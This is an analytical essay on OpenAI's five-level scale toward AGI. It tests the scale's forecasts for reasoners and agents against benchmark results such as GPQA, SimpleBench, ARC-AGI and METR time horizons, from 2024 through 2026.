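# OpenAI's five-level scale toward AGI as a forecast of progress

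## What OpenAI's scale said in July 2024, and what it predicted

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do, rather than only play chess or translate. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, but the most relevant one here comes from OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI says its purpose is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition excludes tools that need a person at every step and systems that can pass exams but can't do a job.

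OpenAI has not always kept to that wording. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans". According to Time, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, defines AGI financially, as a system that can generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. With several definitions in use, nobody outside the company could check a statement that OpenAI was "close to AGI". In July 2024 it became known that the company had drawn up a scale with intermediate steps.

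### The Bloomberg report

OpenAI's leaders presented the scale to staff at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it on 11 July. Nearly everything written about the scale since then is based on that article and the OpenAI chart Bloomberg reproduced with it. The chart's five levels were Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, the leaders told staff that OpenAI's systems were at level 1 but "on the cusp" of level 2.

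They had some grounds for saying so. The Decoder reports that at the same meeting OpenAI showed a model based on GPT-4, the technology then behind ChatGPT, with new abilities that approached human-like thinking. Reuters had described an OpenAI project called Strawberry (earlier Q*), which aimed at AI that could plan ahead and solve problems with many steps, and The Decoder guessed that the demonstration drew on it. The people who made the forecast about level 2 had therefore already seen a prototype, but there is no sign that they had anything comparable for levels 3 to 5.

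OpenAI intended to share the scale with investors and others outside the company, according to Valverde's *OpenAI Unveils Five-Tier System to Track AI Progress Beyond Human* (2024). It seems to have kept a fuller document internal for at least a year. In mid-2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating their partnership, TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* described an internal paper on "Five Levels of AGI" as confidential. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025), which summarises a Wired article on the dispute, likewise refers to unreleased OpenAI research. The internal paper may well contain more precise tests for each level. Outsiders had only two sets of short phrases, those on the chart and the mostly more demanding ones in the text of Bloomberg's article.

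| Level | Chart definition | Reported threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The conversational AI already available in 2024 |
| 2 Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can act for a user over several days |
| 4 Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with innovations |
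| 5 Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The gap is widest at level 3. A program that books a restaurant table has taken an action, but working for several days on someone's behalf also requires the system to keep track of what it is doing and recover from its own mistakes without help. At level 4, the difference is whether the system or the person using it has the idea. Software that searches old patents for an engineer aids invention, but the engineer is still the inventor. Journalists tended to take the stronger sense. For example, TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale for measuring how smart their AI models* describes level 4 systems as inventing new ideas and concepts.

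Level 2 is less clear. Compared with the chart, the reported threshold requires matching a more educated person (someone with a doctorate), but only on basic problems. It is also unclear whether the person or the machine is supposed to work without tools. Goldman's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, quotes the full phrase, in which the human has no tools, but The Decoder's paraphrase can be read as putting the restriction on the machine. This matters when a model can search the web or run code while it works.

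### How DeepMind had done it

Eight months earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, had posted a similar scale. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on two separate measures. One is performance compared with adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system is at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at least at the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one (originally "Virtuoso") at least at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

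The other is generality, which is whether the system performs that well on one clearly scoped task or on most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, counts as superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT in September 2023 counts as general but only Emerging, even though it was Competent at short essays and simple coding.

For forecasting, the important difference is that the order of OpenAI's levels is a claim about how the technology would develop, which events could contradict. The levels are different activities, and reasoning doesn't logically have to come before acting, or acting before inventing. DeepMind's order can't turn out wrong, because a system that beats 90% of skilled adults also beats 50% of them.

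DeepMind's researchers had in fact put two of those activities the other way round. They treat autonomy as a third matter, with its own six levels (0 to 5) for how people and AI share the work. Their example for autonomy level 4, "AI as an Expert", is the use of AI to advance scientific discovery. "AI as an Agent" is level 5, and they expected it to become workable only with Exceptional AGI or with superintelligence. Their agent is fully autonomous, a stronger notion than OpenAI's, so the two orders don't strictly conflict. Still, one leading laboratory had agents arriving after AI-led discovery and another had them arriving before. (Axios wrote that neither company's five levels refer to AI acting on its own initiative. That is true of DeepMind's five performance levels, but it passes over the autonomy levels in the same paper.)

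The DeepMind scheme is more exact than OpenAI's, but less exact than its percentiles suggest. Morris and colleagues propose no standard set of test tasks and don't say what share of tasks a system would have to pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades several ways of defining AGI, gives the scheme high marks for treating generality explicitly but only partial marks for how it ties levels to percentiles. It also finds no set procedure for revising the levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the DeepMind framework and still concludes that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, so the vagueness of OpenAI's scale partly reflected the state of the field.

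### Early objections

The day after the Bloomberg report, Goldman complained in Fortune that AGI was not on the list, and asked whether it was level 5, level 4 if an AI helped to invent a cure for cancer, or a level 6 still to come. The answer mattered financially because, under OpenAI's rules at the time, the board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover a system that qualified.

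The Decoder equated the charter's AGI with level 5, which is a natural but inexact reading. The charter compares AI with people at their work, while level 5 is about a whole organization. A system could outperform most accountants and programmers and still run a company badly. Morris and colleagues matched the charter definition to "Exceptional," the second-highest level on their own scale.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a partial reply in an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January 2025. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that, of the five levels, "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". The hope was that the levels would give "more specific grounding" on progress than a yes-or-no question could. This is a reasonable defence of the chart, since a scale of intermediate steps can track progress without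 labelling one of them AGI. But Altman did not answer Goldman's question, because he did not say which level OpenAI itself would call AGI.

In the same interview, Altman said that if you could hire an AI as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer, many people would call that "AGI-ish" (Keegan, 2025, *Altman*). On the five-level scale, such an employee sounds much more like a strong level 3 than a level 5. Two readers could therefore both cite OpenAI and still expect AGI years apart, if one took it to mean level 5 and the other went by this remark.

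PYMNTS announced in a headline that OpenAI's new model "Passes AGI Threshold", based on its score of 87.5% on a single reasoning test, ARC-AGI. According to Altman, 85% counted as a pass on that test.

Arguably, the upper levels also describe something beyond human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. No single person can do the work of a large company, so a system that could would seem closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The same is true of a level 4 system if its innovations are ones that human experts had looked for and missed. But the chart doesn't specify the organization's size, and many copies of a fairly ordinary AI worker might staff a call centre without being brilliant at anything. Levels 4 and 5 each cover such a wide range of abilities that the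 objection seems right only on the more demanding readings of them.

Axios worried that OpenAI was moving its "hand-waving from one set of words to another", since "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI. TechRadar was more favorable and thought the levels could become a common standard for comparing different companies' models. Which of them is right depends on the level, because "several days" can be measured, but "human-level" can't be until somebody specifies which humans and which problems.

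The scale may also have been marketing. Goldman pointed out that being on the verge of level 2 was convenient for OpenAI, since it showed the company was keeping up without advancing fast enough to alarm people. OpenAI also planned to show the scale to investors, which gave it a reason to depict progress as a series of steady steps. *Artificial General Intelligence*, The Enlightened Spectator's history of OpenAI's changing definitions, finds signs of "strategic ambiguity" in them, meaning wording loose enough for each audience to interpret as it prefers. It also gives an innocent explanation, that a young field revises its rough first guesses, and does not choose between the two.

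Nobody can determine OpenAI's motive from a chart, and the motive hardly matters for judging the forecast, since a company can have a commercial interest in a prediction and still be right. But that interest is a good reason not to let OpenAI decide when each level was reached.

### What can be tested

Forecasters are normally scored on predictions such as a 70% chance of an event by a given date, and their scores over many forecasts form a track record. OpenAI's scale can't be scored this way because it had no dates or probabilities, and the chart named no benchmark that would show when a system had reached a level.

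The scale did predict an order, and in 2024 that order could have proved wrong. Many people work unsupervised for days without a doctorate, and many firms get by without inventing anything. AI could plausibly have broken the sequence by becoming a dependable office worker long before it could match a scientist on hard problems, or by running a simple business before it had an original idea.

The weak wording of level 4 (aiding invention) is much easier to meet than the strong wording of level 3 (acting for days). Comparing the two could make the levels appear to have been reached out of order when they weren't, so each comparison has to use a single column of the table.

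Executives gave the timing in separate statements. The phrase "on the cusp" was itself a loose forecast for level 2. The Decoder reported in July 2024 that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, expected doctorate-level AI in a year and a half, or around the start of 2026. The same report said that Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, thought reliable agents would not arrive until GPT-6, two generations later. Altman was more hopeful. Time reports that in January 2025 he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and told Bloomberg that AGI would probably come during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. More claims accompanied product releases, including the reasoning model o1 in 2024 and the web-browsing agent Operator in 2025.

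To compare such statements with what happened, each level needs three dates:

1. When did an OpenAI executive claim that the level had arrived?
2. When did a system first meet the chart definition?
3. When did a system first meet the reported threshold?

If the first date falls well before the third, the company announced the level early by the stricter standard, even if the announcement was justified by the looser one. Comparing the second dates across levels, and separately the third dates, tests whether the levels were reached in the predicted order. Some of these dates will be ranges, because "basic problem-solving" and "innovations" have no precise threshold, and because a laboratory may have a working system months before the public can try it.

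## Level 2: o1 and the claim of human-level reasoning, 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. About nine weeks earlier, in July, its leaders had told staff that the company was on the cusp of level 2. That statement was accurate if o1 belonged at level 2. Altman first placed o1 at the beginning of that level. About two weeks later he said that OpenAI had clearly reached level 2, although it had released no better version in between.

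### How o1 differed from GPT-4o

o1 wrote out its working, often at length, before answering a question, whereas GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, started its reply immediately. This working is usually called a chain of thought. People could already get something like it from older models by telling them to think step by step, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it well.

Language models first learn by predicting the next word of a text. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, the key to o1 was a further stage called reinforcement learning. Broadly, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that lead to good answers more likely. OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives few details of the method, but it says o1 got better at noticing its mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones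 and dropping approaches that weren't working.

OpenAI also let the model use far more computation on each answer. OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rising steadily with more training and with more time spent per question. The charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each similar gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation.

o1's measured ability depended on how many attempts it made at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring system ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI based its statement that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the country on the 93% score.

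OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons, and showed users a summary that the model wrote. Outsiders could therefore check o1's answers but not how it had reached them.

### From "the beginning" of level 2 to "clearly"

When he unveiled o1, Altman called it "still flawed, still limited". At a T-Mobile event in San Francisco on 18 September, he said that o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*. He compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and told the audience to expect improvements like those between GPT-2 and GPT-4. McKay (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, reported the same talk and listed chatbots as the "current state" and reasoners as "emerging", so at least one journalist did not understand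 him to be claiming that level 2 was complete.

On 1 October, at OpenAI's DevDay conference, the company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, asked Altman how close they were to AGI. Altman went through the five levels and said that "we clearly got to level two with O1", according to the transcript in *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). The only support he gave was that o1 was "a very smart model" that could do impressive cognitive tasks. He cited no test and did not say what would have shown that o1 had not reached level two.

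At the T-Mobile event, Altman also said that the move from level 1 to level 2 "took a while" but that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". At DevDay he put level 3 in the "not-distant future". He was a little less certain about systems that speed up scientific discovery, but did not think they were far off either. He expected "very steep progress" over the next two years and said it was hard to see much beyond that.

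### What the exam results showed

OpenAI's main evidence for expert-level reasoning was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the Diamond set came from 448 questions written by specialists and includes only those that two experts both got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong. The non-experts could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average, but they scored only 34% on all 448 questions, where guessing would give 25%.

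OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to take the Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70%. The launch post has these results for the models, with one attempt per question on GPQA and AIME:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Physics only | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Biology only | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Chemistry only | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
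| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

o1's lead over the experts was narrow, at about 15 questions out of 198. o1-preview, the version that people could use, led by about seven. Most of o1's lead came from physics. In chemistry, it scored below the experts' overall average. OpenAI did not break down the experts' results by subject, so it is unclear whether o1 would have beaten the chemists at chemistry.

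o1's improvement over GPT-4o is harder to dispute. Understanding AI's writer found it "surprisingly difficult" to invent puzzles that o1 couldn't solve. It did much better than rival models, correctly answering, for example, that 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters and that filling a car with helium won't make it float away. One of GPQA's authors thought it plausible that o1 was a fundamental improvement in core reasoning.

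OpenAI wrote that the GPQA result showed o1 was better at some problems that a person with a doctorate would be expected to solve, not that it was "more capable than a PhD in all respects". Altman left out that qualification at DevDay less than three weeks later.

### Research code and trick questions

Other tests gave much weaker results. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SciCode*, built a benchmark from code that scientists had written for their own research, including methods from Nobel Prize-winning studies. Each main problem consists of several smaller ones, and a model solves it only if every part works. In the standard version, the model gets no background explanation and has to build on its own earlier answers, including any mistakes. On SciCode's *Leaderboard*, o1-preview solved five of the 65 main problems in the test set (7.7%) and GPT-4o solved one (1.5%). On the smaller problems,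 o1-preview scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o, 28.5% compared with 25.0%.

The score is almost certainly too low, which makes it weaker evidence against the claim that o1-preview matched people with doctorates. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked the test problem by problem and found 192 defects that made it reject correct solutions, such as wrong reference answers and instructions that left out a necessary convention. The defects affected 91% of the main problems. Twelve models from 2026 solved between 9% and 27% of the main problems on the original test and between 69% and 92% on the corrected one. Hu and colleagues did not retest o1-preview, and they gave the newer models the background text, so o1-preview's corrected score cannot be worked out.

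SciCode is also the wrong test for level 2. A video from the week of DevDay, *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, argued that SciCode suits level 4 better, and that seems right. Most people with a doctorate in ecology couldn't write a quantum chemistry simulation, even though they can reason.

The video's maker had also created SimpleBench, whose results are much harder to reconcile with Altman's claim. Epoch AI describes the test as 213 easily understood multiple-choice questions with six options each, covering where objects end up, how people behave and whether the wording contains a trick. According to SimpleBench, people without special training scored 83.7% and o1-preview scored 41.7%. The human figure comes from only nine people, but that is enough to make a 42-point gap convincing. Because the questions were meant to be hard for the models of the time, the test can't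 show how often o1 would go wrong in ordinary use.

Despite that result, SimpleBench's creator leaned towards accepting Altman's claim, arguing that it had become easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails than one that the adult solves and o1 fails. That may well have been true in October 2024, but it mostly reflects how easy it is to write a hard physics question. It doesn't show whether o1 could reliably answer simple questions.

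### Why the word "basic" matters

The reported threshold for level 2 was solving *basic* problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. The word "basic" makes the threshold easier to meet because the system doesn't have to do research, but also harder because people with doctorates hardly ever fail at basic problems. A physicist who gets 70% on GPQA Diamond should get nearly everything right on a test that an ordinary adult can pass.

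A good result on a hard exam is strong evidence that a person can do easier things, because people normally learn those first. This inference fails for o1-preview, which answered 89% of the doctoral-level physics questions correctly but fewer than half of the SimpleBench questions. Strong results on exam questions therefore weren't enough to meet the reported threshold.

o1's results on GPQA Diamond support Altman's claim, at least in physics, if "basic" means textbook problems in the person's own subject. The benchmark is more than hard enough to test that. But neither wording of level 2 limits problem-solving to academic subjects. The chart's looser definition, "human-level problem-solving", doesn't fully support the claim either, because non-specialists beat o1-preview on SimpleBench.

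Altman's first verdict on o1 was probably the fairest. The model had reached human level on written exam problems in science and mathematics, which fits the beginning of level 2, but the evidence did not justify the word "clearly".

### When the doubt went away

OpenAI previewed a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December 2024. It did very well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, quotes the test's creator, François Chollet, who was impressed but said that there were still a "fair number" of simple tasks o3 could not solve. In May 2025, seven months after DevDay, o3 scored only 3% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, which supported his point. o3 was a better model than the one Altman had been talking about at the time of DevDay. Critics of AGI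 claims cited the score in posts such as *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

The gap then closed quickly. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, lists GPT-6 at 95.0% in September 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four small teams in the annual ARC Prize contest also passed 85%, using solutions that run offline, and that the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year. On this measure, Altman's forecast of two years of very steep progress was correct.

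Scores on SimpleBench rose similarly, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had reached 81.9%. This is still below the human score of 83.7%, but with only nine people in the comparison, the difference is not meaningful. AI models therefore met the stricter reading of level 2 for problems set in words at some point in 2026, around two years after Altman's claim. Murati's guess that doctorate-level AI would arrive around the start of 2026 was off by months at most.

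Leading models do much worse than people on problems that involve looking at something. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* tested six of them on visual tasks such as counting regions or tangled loops. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 9 out of 85 (about 11%), while three people averaged 96%.

Newer models did far better on an easier test that Google published in November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. At least one of five recent models had gotten each question wrong before it was included. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8% when a model had to get a question and its close variants right every time.

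Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time, which had set o1 apart, helped much less with pictures than with text. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest under the stricter rule, at 92.4%. The questions come in 136 groups of four, so the model got at least one question wrong in about ten groups. People would also make occasional mistakes under such a strict rule, though probably not on questions about coffee mugs.

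## Level 3: agents from Operator to multi-day tasks, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's executives made forecasts about level 3 before the company had an agent to sell. Kevin Weil, the product chief who had questioned Altman at DevDay, predicted that agents would go mainstream in 2025, and Altman thought the first ones might "join the workforce" that year. Unlike "on the cusp", these forecasts included a date, but neither man said how many users or workers it would take for his forecast to be correct.

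OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025. At the end of the launch broadcast, Altman called it "the beginning of our step into Agents Level 3", according to GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025). This was a modest claim, like his first one about o1. If a first step counts, he had been right that level 2 would lead to level 3 "relatively quickly", since o1-preview had come out only 19 weeks earlier. But Anthropic got there before OpenAI, having shown a model using a computer three months before Operator.

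### How Operator worked

Operator controlled a web browser that ran on a remote computer. The user typed a request, and a model called Computer-Using Agent then worked in a loop:

1. It looked at a screenshot of the page.
2. It wrote a short plan, such as adding organic eggs to the shopping cart.
3. It clicked or typed something.
4. It took a new screenshot to see what had changed, and planned again.

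The loop ran until the model decided it had finished or needed help. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and to hand the browser back to the user for passwords and payment details.

Working from screenshots let AI agents use far more websites. Before that, a developer who wanted an AI to buy groceries needed the shop to offer an API, a channel through which programs exchange instructions and data, and most sites didn't have one.

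The model combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, the method behind o1. This supports OpenAI's decision to put reasoners before agents, because the planning in step 2 is a small piece of reasoning. However, Anthropic showed its own agent before it had released a reasoning model, so such training helped but wasn't necessary.

Operator was not very good at using computers. It scored below people on two tests, though both scores were the highest published at the time. On OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary operating systems such as Linux, it scored 38.1%, while people scored 72.4%. On WebArena, which tests agents on shopping sites, forums and similar pages, it scored 58.1%. OpenAI's presenters warned that it made mistakes, "sometimes embarrassing ones".

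### A restaurant booking under both definitions

In the broadcast, a presenter asked Operator for a table for two at a San Francisco restaurant at 7 pm. It opened the booking site OpenTable, which had placed him in Virginia, and corrected the city. Nothing was free at 7, so it offered 7:45 and waited for his answer. All this took about 50 seconds. He agreed, but the table was gone, so Operator started looking for another time.

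That meets the chart's definition but falls far short of the reported threshold of several days. Organizing a dinner for 40 colleagues would be a fairer test. The agent would have to ask everyone about dates and allergies, follow up with people who didn't reply, and start again if the restaurant cancelled. Operator would have failed early because it had trouble with calendars and OpenAI required users to supervise it closely on email sites.

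The presenter said he had done all his errands for the week in about 15 minutes. But these were separate short tasks, so if Operator bought the wrong eggs, the dentist's appointment would still be fine. In a longer task, such as planning a dinner over several days, a wrong date on the first day can ruin everything after it.

The chart defines level 3 so loosely that it is hard to say when AI first met the definition. The latest defensible date is January 2025, but developers could already connect a model to a shop's API and have it place an order, which is also an action. By that date, o1 had not fully met the chart's definition of level 2. Going by the chart alone, agents therefore arguably came before reasoners, the reverse of the predicted order.

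### Whether agents joined the workforce in 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent and said it would close the separate Operator site within weeks. Its note about the change did not mention the levels.

AI agents in 2025 rarely matched professionals on freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. Some companies did use agents that year, particularly for programming, so Altman's hedged forecast ("might") was not exactly wrong, but few employers would have called these systems colleagues.

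Weil's forecast was a few months early. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the shift to the beginning of 2026, when ordinary people began letting Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Anthropic's Claude Code and a program called OpenClaw manage their files, calendars and browsers.

People also began to give agents longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. Axios reported that 25.6% gave it a task of more than eight hours, and among individual users that share had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. A model estimated the task lengths from a small sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. These figures include requests that Codex failed to carry out.

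### Days of running and days of work

The reported threshold of "several days" could mean how long the agent runs or how long the task would take a person. Taken literally, it means the agent's running time, and by that measure OpenAI was fairly close by late 2025. Its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max worked without interruption for more than 24 hours in internal tests, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Makes Coding Leap With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Launch*.

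Running time is a bad measure of ability, though. By that measure, a slow agent would score higher than a fast one on the same task, and an agent that spent a week making no progress would score higher than both.

Adding up the running time of many agents is even less informative. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. The figure is a total across agents running in parallel, as eWEEK's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and comes to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. It doesn't show that any one agent worked independently for days, since thirty agents running for 50 minutes each would produce about the same number.

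METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

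The estimates rose quickly:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's 2025 estimate was roughly seven months, a rate that would have taken the horizon from one hour in March 2025 to only about seven hours by November 2026.

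Twenty-seven hours is a little over three eight-hour workdays, so it just about counts as several days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This looks generous, since a working week is closer to 40 hours.

Neither number is precise. METR's task set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer until January 2026, when METR raised the number to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that METR had corrected a mistake that inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. The human times are uncertain too, because METR had to estimate them for some tasks that no human tester completed.

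*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of up to that size in the November figure, the true horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The lower end is a day and a half of working time, which is short of several days. So there is good evidence that agents were improving very fast, but weaker evidence that they had reached the several-day threshold by November 2026.

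Doublings of the time horizon also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress since early 2025, all of it above 30 minutes, more impressive than earlier progress.

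### The same agents on ordinary work

METR's tasks, unlike most real work, have answers that a computer or a grader can check. OpenAI's researchers are a useful comparison because they give agents whatever work they need done.

OpenAI published success rates for this work in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which count only tasks that agents finished without human help:

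| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement is large, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The agents also still failed more than half the time on an afternoon's work. Their success rate fell by about a quarter between the two bands. If it fell by the same proportion with each doubling in task length, agents would complete around 20% of tasks lasting two to four workdays. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, but the true figure would have to be far higher to match METR's.

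Part of the difference arises because OpenAI disqualifies a task after a single intervention, even if the researcher only answered a question that a human assistant would also have asked. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. Researchers also don't know in advance whether what they ask for is possible, whereas a test designer usually does.

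Agents' success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

METR found a similar weakness on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent given several days of work usually has to make judgments too, such as which problem to fix first or when a draft is good enough to send.

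The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are closer to what an ordinary customer would want. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had scored 41.3%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent 13 months earlier. This is the strongest evidence that agents had become useful outside programming. OpenAI drew up the five-level scale, but its GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21% in Anthropic's comparison.

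### How often an agent has to succeed

Neither wording of level 3 includes a success rate, and the date agents reach it depends heavily on the rate we choose. METR's headline figures use 50%. At that rate, an agent given ten three-day tasks would fail about five, and the user might have to check all ten to find the failures.

Time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. GPT-5's is 25 minutes instead of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR results quoted in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Opus 4.6's is just over one hour instead of 14 hours 30 minutes. If the best models of November 2026 had a similar gap, they would reach 80% on tasks of roughly two to five hours. If horizons kept doubling at the pace METR currently measures, models would reach 80% on three-day tasks in the second half of 2027.

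Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even this is far too optimistic for real work. His figures imply that agents inside OpenAI were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes, while projections of METR's trend gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, more than a hundred times longer. He is right that the projections were too high, but they were high even by METR's standards, since 26.7 hours is almost the same as the 50% horizon that METR measured in November. The gap between METR's tests and work inside OpenAI is probably closer to tenfold or twentyfold.

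An 80% requirement may be a little harsh, since METR's human testers also gave up or submitted wrong answers. But 50% seems too lenient for a system that acts on someone's behalf, sometimes with their money.

Agents had therefore reached Level 3 by January 2025 under the chart definition. Under the reported threshold, measured in human working time, they reached it around autumn 2026 for software tasks with checkable answers, at a 50% success rate. They had not reached it by December 2026 for ordinary work or at an 80% success rate. Mustafa Suleyman guessed in 2024 that reliable agents would not come before GPT-6, which was closer than the forecasts for 2025 but may have been slightly optimistic.

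## Levels 4 and 5: AI that innovates and AI that runs an organization, 2025 to 2026

At DevDay in 2024, Altman said only that systems that speed up scientific discovery were not far off. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". He dated agents that do "real cognitive work" to 2025 and thought useful robots might come in 2027. The agents match level 3 and the systems with novel insights match level 4, though Altman didn't use the numbers, and the scale has no level for robots. Fortune (2025) reported that some readers accused him of shameless hype.

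The standard of "novel insights" is easy to meet if any small new observation counts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models* reports that Pachocki told Nature there was already "significant evidence" that models could discover such insights. He also said that AI able to earn money and do research by itself was closest to what he had once thought of as AGI.

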